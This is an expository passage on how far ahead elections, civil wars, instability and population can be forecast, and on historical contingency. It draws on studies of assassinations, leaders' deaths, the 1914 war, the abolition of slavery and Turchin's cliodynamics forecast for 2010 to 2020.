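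Legislative elections are easier to predict early than presidential ones. Two hundred days before the vote, the average error was 3.3 points for legislative elections and 5.9 for presidential ones, though the gap had almost closed by election day. Voters often have lasting attachments to a party but may know little about a presidential candidate until the campaign. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) report that polls for British parliamentary elections begin to take shape years before the vote. American presidential polls taken 300 days ahead have almost no predictive value, according to an analysis by Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien in Washington Monthly.

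Forecasters can predict elections better by correcting the polls than by taking them at face value. If early leads usually shrink by half, for example, halving today's lead gives a better prediction. In *Election Forecasting*, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien made corrections of this kind, using each party's usual support as well as the polls. For American presidential elections, their typical error on the last day was about three points, and their error 48 days ahead was not statistically distinguishable from that. Allowing half a point more error let them forecast 86 days ahead.

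These lead times show when waiting for more polls stops helping much. Jennings and colleagues compared early forecasts with late ones, not with a simple baseline such as the previous election's result, so we cannot tell from the lead times when polls begin to beat such a baseline. A party that always wins about 8%, for example, is easy to predict even without polls. The method also had some hindsight, because it estimated each party's usual support from the same elections it was forecasting.

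Polls can be fairly accurate about vote shares and still get the winner wrong, as the American election of 2024 showed. Polls in the last two weeks of the campaign missed the margin between the parties by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020, according to *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. State polls were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944. Yet *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports that the candidate ahead in a poll won only 70% of the time, the lowest figure since at least 1998, compared with an average of 78% since that year. Many races in 2024 were so close that even a small error could put the wrong candidate ahead.

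A rough calculation shows that the chance of naming the winner falls as the horizon lengthens. If errors follow a normal distribution and favour neither side, an average error of 3.3 points in the margin gives a candidate who leads by five points about an 89% chance of winning. 200 days before the election, the average error is 5.9 points in each candidate's share, or about 11.8 points in the margin of a two-candidate race, and the same lead gives only about a 63% chance.

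Some of the remaining error comes from missing information. AAPOR found that most Americans voted for the same party in 2024 as in 2020, so pollsters who knew exactly who would vote, and how those people had voted before, could have predicted the result almost perfectly. Polls have also underestimated Republicans in three presidential elections in a row. This bias is hard to correct in advance because the polls showed almost none of it in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and over the longer run they have underestimated each party about equally often.

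### Civil wars and the fall of governments

A forecaster can have a high accuracy rate on war without predicting any new wars. Suppose that 30 of 150 countries are at war. A year later, 27 of them are still fighting, and war has started in three of the other 120. Someone who predicted no change would be right about 144 countries, or 96%, but would have missed every new war. The continuation of conflicts is much easier to predict than their onset, so a single accuracy figure for both is a poor measure of how well someone predicts onset.

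The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built a model to forecast only the onset of political instability. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the model, which covers civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a democracy or of the state itself. For each of 117 onsets between 1955 and 2003, the group compared the affected country with three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, using data from two years before the onset.

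They tried many explanations of conflict, including inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports, but needed only four variables:

- the type of political regime
- infant mortality compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

The type of regime mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies. The model correctly classified just over 80% of both the onsets of instability and the stable cases two years ahead. Four years ahead, its accuracy was still 75%.

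The slow decline is understandable because a country's infant mortality and political system usually change little in two years. The model mostly identifies fragile countries, and contains little information about what will set off a crisis or when. It resembles the long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation in this respect.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested how the model would have performed from 1995 to 2004 if an analyst had updated it each year with past data. They excluded countries with ongoing instability and treated the riskiest fifth of the rest as warnings.

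| | Instability began | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of 21 onsets of instability. Only about 7% of its warnings were followed by an onset, though this was far above the 0.3% rate for countries without a warning. Someone who predicted stability everywhere would have been right in 98% of cases, compared with the model's 81%, but would have been useless to a government deciding where to send diplomats. Much uncertainty remained even with the warnings. A forecaster who had known the 7% and 0.3% rates in advance and stated them as probabilities would have had a Brier score only about 5% better than someone who knew just the overall base rate.

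This test was less demanding than a real forecast because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, although the variables' weights were based only on past data. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model's predictive power peaked in exactly the test period and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which began in autocracies with fairly low predicted risk, explain only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

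A newer project, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts how many people will die in armed conflict. It publishes new forecasts every month, for countries and for small squares on a map, up to three years ahead. For its 2023/24 prediction contest, teams submitted forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the results. They gave a probability distribution for the number of deaths, and the main score rewarded distributions concentrated near the true number:

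score = average distance of the forecast from the outcome − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Lower scores are better. Suppose a peaceful country has a 10% chance of a clash that kills 500 people and otherwise has no deaths. A forecaster who is certain of zero deaths has an expected score of 50, while one who knows the true probabilities has an expected score of 45, the best possible with that information. Where violence is rare and sudden, even the best possible forecast is only a little better than always predicting peace. In a country already at war, last month's deaths are a useful guide to next month's, so much more of the outcome may be predictable.

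### Population

Demographers can forecast much further ahead because most of the people in their forecasts are already alive. They start with the number of people of each age, subtract expected deaths, and add expected births and migrants. Everyone who will be over 30 in 30 years has already been born, so a mistake about future births cannot affect the projected number of people over 30 then.

Suppose a country of 100 million people has 1.25 million births a year, and a demographer overestimates births by 20%. The projection then adds 250,000 too many people each year. The error is about 1.25% of the population after five years and about 7.5% after 30. It then grows faster, because the projection also includes the children of people who were never born.

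*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, examined past population projections by the United Nations and other agencies. For individual countries, the average error in total population was about 5% five years ahead and 17% after 30 years. The five-year error was partly due to demographers often starting with a poor count of the existing population. Wars and migration also cause errors, even when the existing population is known accurately.

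Forecasts of world population are more accurate than those for single countries, because errors for different countries partly cancel and migration has no effect. In the late 1950s, the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Extending the current growth rate would have done about as well. The population was then about 2.85 billion and growing by 1.8% or 1.9% a year, which gives between 6.1 and 6.4 billion in 2000 if the rate stays the same. World population was therefore predictable four decades ahead, but the forecast does not show that the demographers' method was better than extending a trend. Their method has a clearer advantage for particular age groups, such as pensioners in 2050, because it follows people who are already alive.

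### Comparing the horizons

The horizons below are not strictly comparable, because researchers used different baselines and sometimes none at all.

| Field | Target | Baseline | Usable horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | GDP growth in one quarter | Long-run average | 1–2 quarters | Breitung and Knüppel |
| Growth | GDP growth in a calendar year | Mainly "no change" | About 18 months, with some skill earlier | Isiklar and Lahiri |
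| Inflation | Price rise over a year | Long-run average | 3 quarters, mostly from prices already known | Breitung and Knüppel |
| Recessions | Whether output falls in a given year | Base rate of 12% | Few warnings before the year begins | An and colleagues |
| Elections | Vote in US presidential elections | Average past result | Less than 300 days, from polls alone | Washington Monthly |
| Elections | Party vote shares in legislative elections | Accuracy on the last day | About 4½ months for one extra point of error | Jennings and colleagues |
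| Instability | Onset in a stable country | Matched stable countries | At least 4 years in data up to 2003, with weaker results later | Goldstone and colleagues; Bowlsby and colleagues |
| Population | Total for a country | None | Decades, with an average error of 17% after 30 years | National Research Council |

Where these horizons measure real skill, they are lower bounds on what was possible, like those from forecasting tournaments. A better forecaster could predict further ahead than economists who react too slowly to news or pollsters who misjudge turnout. A weak signal can also go undetected in a short record, as in Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, and some of the horizons are only the longest that anyone tested.

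But a lower bound from one period may not hold in the next. The pattern behind a forecast can disappear because its causes change, as they seem to have done for political instability, or because governments start to rely on it, as Lucas argued. A perfect reasoner might notice such a change sooner than today's researchers, but until the change produced some evidence, it could only use the old pattern.

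## What chance events in history reveal about contingency

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on small or chance events. If a war depended on an accident, even a perfect forecaster would have been unsure about the war until the accident was close. The forecaster might have predicted the war years ahead, without knowing how it would start, if it would have happened without the accident.

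Who holds power can depend on chance, through births and close elections. This makes economies and institutions harder to predict only if a different leader would have produced different results.

### Assassins who missed

On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken treated such assassination attempts as a natural experiment in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Assassins don't choose their targets at random, and troubled countries may have more attempts. But once an assassin fires a gun or sets off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck. The countries whose leaders survived therefore show roughly what would have happened in the others if their leaders had lived.

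Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison included only attempts in which the assassin used the weapon. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures, such as elections. The deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect.

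A 13-point gap is a net difference of about one country in eight, so most countries would have had the same kind of government whether or not the leader died. The estimate also depends on few events. Even if all 59 dead leaders had been autocrats, 13 points would amount to fewer than eight extra moves to democracy. Part of the gap may come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives one may crack down on opponents.

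The results for war were weaker. Killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way and may have helped end large ones, but it had no clear effect on whether a peaceful country went to war.

### Leaders who died naturally

An assassination can disturb a country in ways unrelated to the quality of its leaders. Jones and Olken (2005) had earlier avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries since 1945 and found 57 such deaths with enough economic data around them.

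For each death, they compared average growth in income per person in the five years before with the five years after. They did not ask whether growth usually rose or fell, but whether it changed by more than it normally does. Suppose that σ is the standard deviation of a country's yearly growth, θ is the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation in quality between a leader and the successor. The variance of the change in growth, divided by its normal variance, is then

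J = 1 + 5θ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

"Do Leaders Matter?" estimates how much national leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The variance of the changes in growth around these deaths was 1.31 times what would be expected if leaders had no effect. If annual growth has a standard deviation of six percentage points and successive leaders are unrelated in quality, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would be under an average leader.

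The same figure implies that differences between leaders account for 0.31/1.31, or about a quarter, of the variance in these changes, and ordinary fluctuations account for the rest. The average change was almost exactly zero, so a forecaster who knew that a leader was about to die and knew nothing about the successor could have predicted an unusually large change in growth, but not its direction. The dead leader's age and time in office did not help to predict the direction either.

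The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points, and was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the leader. In Mozambique, average growth rose from −7.7% a year under Samora Machel to 2.4% after he died in 1986. This is one of the most dramatic cases, and growth hardly changed after many other leaders' deaths. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis with each death dated five or six years too early, and the effect disappeared.

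Berry and Fowler (2021) reached a similar result by another method in *Leadership or luck?*. They measured how well the identity of a country's leader explained its economic record, then shuffled the order of the leaders many times and measured it again. Leaders in their true order explained more of the record than expected by chance, especially in autocracies. In the United States, governors affected budgets and crime but not overall prosperity, and the study found no evidence that mayors affected any of these.

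The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain. Berry and Fowler report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings found at least as much variation due to leaders in democracies as in autocracies. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. So even when leaders clearly matter in general, it can be unclear which ones did.

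These methods can also miss large effects. If successive leaders are very similar, with a ρ of 0.9, J falls from 1.31 to 1.03 even though θ is still 1.5 points, and 57 deaths are too few to detect a difference that small. This is a particular problem in democracies, where a colleague from the same party usually replaces a leader who dies. Finding no effect in democracies is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if the other party had won the last election.

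A comparison of a few years before and after a leader's death also misses effects that take decades, such as those of a new school system or a redrawn border. And a leader can shape the later period by choosing the successor or promoting the people who compete for the job. The comparison then attributes part of the dead leader's influence to the successor.

### Rules for imagining what did not happen

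To judge whether a particular event depended on chance, historians use counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Averages over many deaths can't settle a single case. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games". Levy (2015) replies in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that historians can hardly avoid them, because nearly every claim that one thing caused another implies that the result would probably have been different without it. Levy also sets out rules to make counterfactuals less arbitrary.

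The most important rule when imagining a different past is to change as little as possible. Al Gore could have won the presidency in 2000 with only a few different ballots in Florida, but for the Soviet Union to have been a democracy in 1945, so much earlier history would have to change that nobody could say what else would be different. The historian should also state exactly what changes and what result is supposed to follow, and the assumptions must be consistent with each other. Robert Fogel, who estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, supposed that cars would have developed sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

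In an argument about how history could have gone differently, each step from the hypothetical change to the result needs support from evidence or from a theory that has passed tests elsewhere. Long chains are weak even when every step is likely, because the chance that all the steps hold falls with each one added. It is hard to name a future president decades ahead for the same reason.

Levy also asks historians to consider whether something else would have brought history back to its original course. In 1965 the United States escalated the Vietnam War after an attack on its base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. A small accident can therefore be pure chance even if its supposed consequences would have happened without it. Frank Harvey, for example, has argued that Al Gore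 would probably have invaded Iraq too if he had won the 2000 election.

### The outbreak of war in 1914

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Another conspirator had already thrown a bomb at the archduke's car that day and missed. Princip got his chance because the driver later took a wrong turn and stopped near him. Levy considers the plot to have been more likely to fail than succeed, given the situation beforehand, so imagining its failure requires only a small change to history. Historians disagree about whether the First World War would have happened anyway.

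Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, argues that the First World War was avoidable because three largely independent developments had to coincide to cause it. Austrian leaders became determined to destroy Serbia, German leaders became willing to encourage them, and Russian leaders became willing to risk war in Serbia's defence. If the Austrian and German changes had come even two years apart, there might have been no war. Lebow believes that if Europe had avoided war in 1914, it would have had at least an even chance of staying peaceful for the next decade. One reason, according to Levy's summary, is that Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a more defensive military plan by 1917.

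Levy accepts this picture of 1917 but draws the opposite conclusion. German leaders could foresee it too, and many historians think that fear of Russia's growth was a major reason they chose war in 1914. That fear would have become stronger each year, so they would probably have found another occasion to fight before it was too late. Paul Schroeder asks what it would have taken to keep the peace, and concludes that too many things would have had to change and that they were too hard to change.

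The two views are easier to compare as yearly risks. An even chance of peace over ten years means a risk of general war of about 7% a year. Someone who thinks war was 80% likely within three years is assuming a risk of about 40% a year. Between 1905 and 1913, the great powers went through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans without fighting one another. At 40% a year, the chance of nine years without a general war would have been about 1%. The higher figure is therefore plausible only if the danger had recently risen a great deal. Germany's fear of Russia is a good reason to think it had risen, but doesn't show by how much.

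Lebow also argues that if the war had been inevitable, people at the time should have been able to see it coming, but their opinions were divided. This is weaker evidence, because people may have reasoned badly about a war that was very likely.

Even if Levy is right, much of what followed could have been different. Russia would have been better armed for a war that began in 1916, and such a war need not have led to the Bolshevik revolution or to Hitler's rise. A forecaster in 1913 might have been justified in assigning a high probability to a European war within five years, but could not have known its date, its immediate cause or who would govern Russia and Germany afterwards.

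### How imagining alternatives changes people's minds

Historians' judgments of contingency are not very reliable. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand, an error known as hindsight bias. Lebow and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped end the Cold War. Almost all thought that the conflict had to end when and how it did. They also insisted that the crucial agreements could easily have failed without their skill, and did not seem to notice the contradiction.

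Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims would undermine their preferred explanation of the past. They were more willing to accept such claims when they could use them to excuse a failed forecast.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow tested whether experts could become more open to alternative outcomes. In one experiment, experts judged how likely it had been, at different points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that the crisis would end more violently than it did. Some judged all the violent outcomes together. Others first divided them into more specific possibilities, such as a local conflict or a nuclear war, and judged each one. The second group gave the violent outcomes a higher total probability and thought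 they had remained possible for longer.

The higher figure was not necessarily right. Suppose someone thinks there was an 80% chance of peace and a 20% chance of war. When the same person considers a local war, a wider conventional war and a nuclear war separately, each may seem to deserve 10%. The probabilities then add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Tetlock and Lebow warn that people who imagine many alternatives in detail may give too much probability to too many of them. The experiments show that the way a question is asked can change people's judgments about contingency, but they can't measure how contingent history was.

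### Inventions and institutions that appeared more than once

If separate people or societies independently arrive at the same result, that result probably did not depend on an accident in any one of them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

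Simultaneous discoveries show that no single inventor was essential to them, but not that every discovery was bound to come soon. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, on average nobody reaches for about 37% of the apples (e⁻¹), one person reaches for another 37%, and two or more people reach for the remaining 26%. Simultaneous discoveries would therefore be common even if more than a third of possible discoveries went unmade for another generation. Lists of simultaneous discoveries, like Ogburn and Thomas's, also depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same one.

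Farming provides stronger evidence, because some of the societies that invented it had no contact with one another. People began farming independently in southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and several other regions, all within about the last 12,000 years, although our species had existed for at least 200,000 years before that. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that once it became warmer and steadier, farming societies could support more people and tended to displace or absorb their neighbours. States also formed independently in several farming regions, including Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and Peru.

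Someone who understood these causes 12,000 years ago might have predicted that farming and states would appear somewhere, but would have found it much harder to predict when. States formed in Mesopotamia roughly 3,000 years earlier than in Mexico. People in California and most of Australia did not farm before Europeans arrived. A delay of 3,000 years is short compared with the history of our species, but it can determine which societies conquer others.

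### Whether the abolition of slavery was contingent

Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and almost every country abolished it between the late eighteenth and twentieth centuries. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery could still be widespread today if history had gone differently. He points out that the British campaign against it grew from a small group of activists, many of them Quakers, and that the Netherlands was also a rich trading country but had no comparable movement. He also notes that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour on a huge scale, so a modern industrial economy does not rule out forced labour.

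MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution gave the British abolition campaign its opportunity. Losing the colonies made people in Britain anxious about the empire's moral standing, and opposing the slave trade was a way to restore it. The Revolution also separated Caribbean slave owners from North American ones, who together might have been strong enough to block abolition.

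Other historians emphasise causes of abolition that did not depend on a few activists. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined in economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still prospering when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. This weakens the view that economics made abolition inevitable. But Drescher also stressed the mass petitions against slavery, which suggest that support for the movement extended far beyond its leaders. Thomas Haskell argued that the growth of markets taught people to feel responsible for distant consequences of their actions. Manisha Sinha's history of abolition treats resistance by enslaved people, including the Haitian Revolution, as central. But enslaved people had resisted in many earlier societies, so their resistance alone does not explain why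 abolition succeeded when it did.

The number of countries that abolished slavery is weaker evidence that abolition was inevitable than it seems. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to end the slave trade, and campaigners borrowed ideas from one another. Unlike farming, abolition therefore did not arise independently many times. Vermont and Pennsylvania acted against slavery before the British campaign became a mass movement, which suggests that some opposition would have arisen without it. It is much less certain that this opposition would have won everywhere, or by the twentieth century.

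### Effects that last for centuries

If early accidents have effects that last for centuries, studies that cover only the few years after a leader's death will greatly understate contingency. Many economists have looked for such effects by comparing places today with the same places long ago. Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades are now among the poorest. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2012 that German towns whose residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s.

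Morgan Kelly challenged the statistics behind this research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence. If a study covers 100 towns in ten regions, and all the towns in a region are alike, it has only ten independent observations. Its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is then about √10, or 3.2, times too large. A value of 4, which would seem decisive, should be about 1.3, which could easily arise by chance.

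Kelly examined 27 studies in leading journals and replaced their historical variables with artificial data that were random except that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the artificial data often explained the modern outcome better than the real variable did. Voth has defended such studies in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2021). Kelly's test does not rule out lasting effects of the past, and it is less damaging to studies that compare close neighbours.

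From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced some districts in Peru to send men to work in its silver and mercury mines. In a 2010 study, Melissa Dell compared households on either side of the old boundary around these districts and found that those inside it consume about 25% less today. This comparison is more convincing because the two sides were similar before the Spanish drew the boundary, though neighbouring households are still not fully independent.

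Persistence also makes some things easier to predict, as in the urn with coloured balls. Nobody could have known where this poverty would be before the Spanish chose the districts, but once they had, a forecaster who expected the effect to last could have predicted part of the pattern centuries ahead.

### Which features of history look contingent

The evidence for contingency is strongest for particulars, such as who rules, when a war begins and which inventor comes first. Who rules can also change a country's economic growth for years, at least where few institutions limit the ruler's power. Inevitability is best supported for developments that have large practical advantages and that many people could discover separately, such as farming, states and calculus, though even their dates could vary by decades or millennia.

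Contingency is hardest to judge for institutions and moral rules that spread around the world from a few places, as abolition did, because there are too few independent examples to show how likely they were to arise. Isolated societies invented farming several times, and a failure in one did not prevent success in another. In a connected world, an accident in one powerful country can affect every other country, so the repeated inventions of the distant past are a poor guide to how predictable the next worldwide institution will be.

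## Cliodynamics and the attempt to forecast instability from long cycles

Farming and states arose independently in several places, which suggests that they had regular causes. Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, argues that the breakdown of states has regular causes too. Cliodynamics, which he named in 2003 after Clio, the Greek muse of history, is the project of turning theories about history into mathematical models and testing them on data from many societies. In 2010 Turchin predicted that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the next ten years, and they did. If the forecast was right because its reasoning was sound, a few national statistics can reveal some political dangers a decade ahead.

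### How pressure builds up

The forecast came from structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone proposed in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions. Goldstone later helped build the Political Instability Task Force's shorter-range model. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compare revolutions with earthquakes because in both, pressure builds slowly until a sudden event releases it. They think the sudden events are difficult or even impossible to predict, but that researchers can measure the pressure.

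According to the theory, instability starts when there are more workers than jobs. Wages grow more slowly than the economy, and employers keep more of what it produces. More people can then become rich or educated enough to compete for power, but the number of powerful positions does not keep up. Some of the disappointed candidates turn against the government and seek support among badly paid workers. If the state is also in debt and few people trust it, it may be unable to contain the conflict.

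Turchin and Korotayev combine these pressures in a political stress index:

index = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

| Component | Measures |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential | GDP per person divided by workers' wages; share of people living in cities; share of people aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilization potential | GDP per person divided by average elite income; number of elites per government job |
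| State fiscal distress | National debt divided by GDP; share of people who distrust the government |

They also multiply the measures within each component. Turchin (2013) explains that young adults count because they are especially open to radical ideas and because a sudden increase in their numbers makes it harder for them to find work.

If each component rises by 20%, the index rises by 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728. An average of the three would rise by only 20%. Multiplying makes sense if angry workers are most dangerous when they have leaders and face a weak state. But the index is not a probability of unrest, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

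Most of the measures come from public statistics, but Turchin and Korotayev calculate the number of elites and their incomes from wages. Let w be workers' wages divided by GDP per person, and e the elites' share of the population. Then

yearly change in e = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

Here w₀ is the wage level at which the elites' share stays constant, and μ₀ sets the speed of change. The elites' share keeps growing as long as w is below w₀, even if wages have begun to recover. This delay helps explain how the model could give a warning years ahead.

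Falling wages make elites richer at first. Suppose workers receive half of a country's output and elites the other half. If relative wages fall by 20%, workers receive 40% and elites 60%, which is a fifth more than before. But if the number of elites has also grown by half, average elite income has fallen by 20%. If the number of government jobs hasn't changed, elite mobilization potential is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, times its earlier level.

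### The forecast for 2010 to 2020

Turchin (2020) recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that audiences at talks about past societies kept asking where the United States was in the cycle. He began collecting American data around 2006. In early 2010, when *Nature* asked scientists for forecasts, he warned of "growing instability" on both sides of the Atlantic in the years to 2020.

To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts political events in each country every year. They looked at data from 1946 to 2018 on peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots of more than 100. In the United States and Britain, both kinds of event became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Both also increased in France, Italy and Spain.

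The forecast beat two simple baselines. Riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so someone who predicted no change or extended the trend would have expected the calm to continue. A long-run average would have been a stronger baseline. The American average since 1946 included the riots of the late 1960s, so a forecaster who expected a return to that average would also have predicted a rise. Turchin's letter did not say how large the rise would be, so the tenfold increase can't count as a further success.

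The choice of measure also leaves some doubt. Most of the decade had passed before Turchin and Korotayev chose to count demonstrations and riots, which they did because revolutions and major government crises are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. The theory is mainly about political violence and the breakdown of states, but peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive's American riot counts against another database and found similar broad trends, but that comparison ended in 2010, so it can't show whether the archive became better at finding small protests during the forecast decade.

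The forecast was also weaker for Europe than for the United States. Turchin had a model of the United States in 2010, but Ortmans and colleagues did not publish the British version until 2017, and in 2020 there was still no full model for France, Italy or Spain. Earlier peaks of unrest had come at different times in different countries, but after 2010 unrest followed nearly the same path in all five, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could have been the 2008 financial crisis, social media or imitation of protests abroad. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that their index leaves out foreign influences.

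### What one success can prove

Turchin predicted that the risk of instability would rise over a decade. He did not predict the Covid-19 pandemic, the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020, or who would lead any country. In *Social Tipping Points and Trend Reversals* (2011), he gives the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire as an example of a trigger that may be impossible to predict. Turchin and Korotayev thought that without Floyd's death, something else would eventually have set off unrest, as long as the pressures remained. Bundy made the same argument about Pleiku, and a single case can't confirm it.

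How much the success should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a rise in unrest was if the theory is wrong. Suppose someone initially gives the theory a 20% chance of being right, and thinks a rise was 90% likely if it is. If a rise was 50% likely anyway, seeing one should increase their confidence to

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

If a rise in unrest was only 10% likely otherwise, the person's confidence should increase to 69%. Many people in 2010 would have put the likelihood at around 10%. Turchin and Korotayev mention the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in 2011 that violence was declining. But 50% seems more reasonable, because unrest was so low in 2010 that it had little room to fall. With a 50% likelihood, it would take three independent successes in a row to raise the person's confidence to 59%, and each test takes a decade.

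In another demographic forecast, made in 2007, Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used population projections to predict where democracy would spread or retreat between 2010 and 2020. Cincotta (2021) judges that the forecasts did surprisingly well overall but predicted too many moves towards democracy. A fair test of long-range demographic forecasting has to count mixed results like this one as well as the successes people remember.

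### Whether the mechanism worked as described

A forecast can be right for the wrong reasons, so it matters whether the steps the theory describes happened. Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, tested those steps on American data and found that they mostly did not happen.

In Turchin's model, elite incomes peak in about 1987 and then fall steeply. Georgescu instead measured elite incomes by the share of national income going to the richest fifth of households, which rose throughout. She measured the number of elites by the share of households earning over $150,000 in 2020 dollars. With these figures, the index stayed flat because rising incomes outweighed rising numbers. A version based on the number of law students and the incomes of law graduates was also mostly flat after 2006, with a peak in 2010.

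These substitutes are also flawed. The richest fifth is always a fifth of households, so its income can't show what happens when more people compete to join the elite. The number of households above a fixed income grows whenever the whole country becomes richer. Georgescu's results show that the steep rise in the index depends on elite figures that Turchin and Korotayev calculated and never checked against data, but the results don't rule out a surplus of elites.

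Georgescu also disputes that a surplus of workers held down American wages. She cites a study of 500 groups of workers from 1980 to 2016, in which automation explained 63% of the differences in how wages changed and labour supply only 11%. Comparing groups can't detect a surplus that lowered everyone's wages equally. But the same study attributes about half of the fall in workers' share of output to automation. If that is right, low wages may still have increased unrest, but a forecaster would need to predict technology as well as population.

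Georgescu found that wages, debt, the share of young adults and distrust of government together explained about 18% of the variation in the yearly number of American demonstrations from 1946 to 2018. This is a harsh test of a theory about changes over decades, because much of the variation from year to year comes from triggering events. Still, even a forecaster who knew these figures in advance could say little about how many demonstrations there would be in any particular year.

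### Cycles and small samples

The 2010 forecast was also based on cycles in past violence, and this basis drew more attention at the time. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, collected 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and other violent events, and found two repeating waves. One was a long "secular cycle", which Turchin and Korotayev say usually lasts two to three centuries. The other lasted about 50 years, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so the next was due around 2020. An early article, the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, presented the forecast as a prediction from a 50-year cycle.

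Three peaks are weak evidence of a cycle. Suppose the gaps between peaks were random and equally likely to be any length from 30 to 70 years. The chance that both gaps would fall between 45 and 55 years is ¼ × ¼, or about 6%. A researcher who examined many countries' histories would probably find a few such patterns by luck. The evidence for the secular cycle is even weaker, because 230 years of American history contain only about one.

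The 50-year cycle also has exceptions, such as the lack of an American peak around 1820. Turchin and Korotayev attribute this to good economic and social conditions. They could be right, but if good conditions can account for a missing peak, it is hard to see what would count against the cycle. The economist Robin Hanson noted on his blog Overcoming Bias that Turchin had found the 50-year cycle in Roman and French history but not in Chinese history, and that the longer waves varied widely in length. He concluded before 2020 that the evidence should only mildly raise expectations of unrest.

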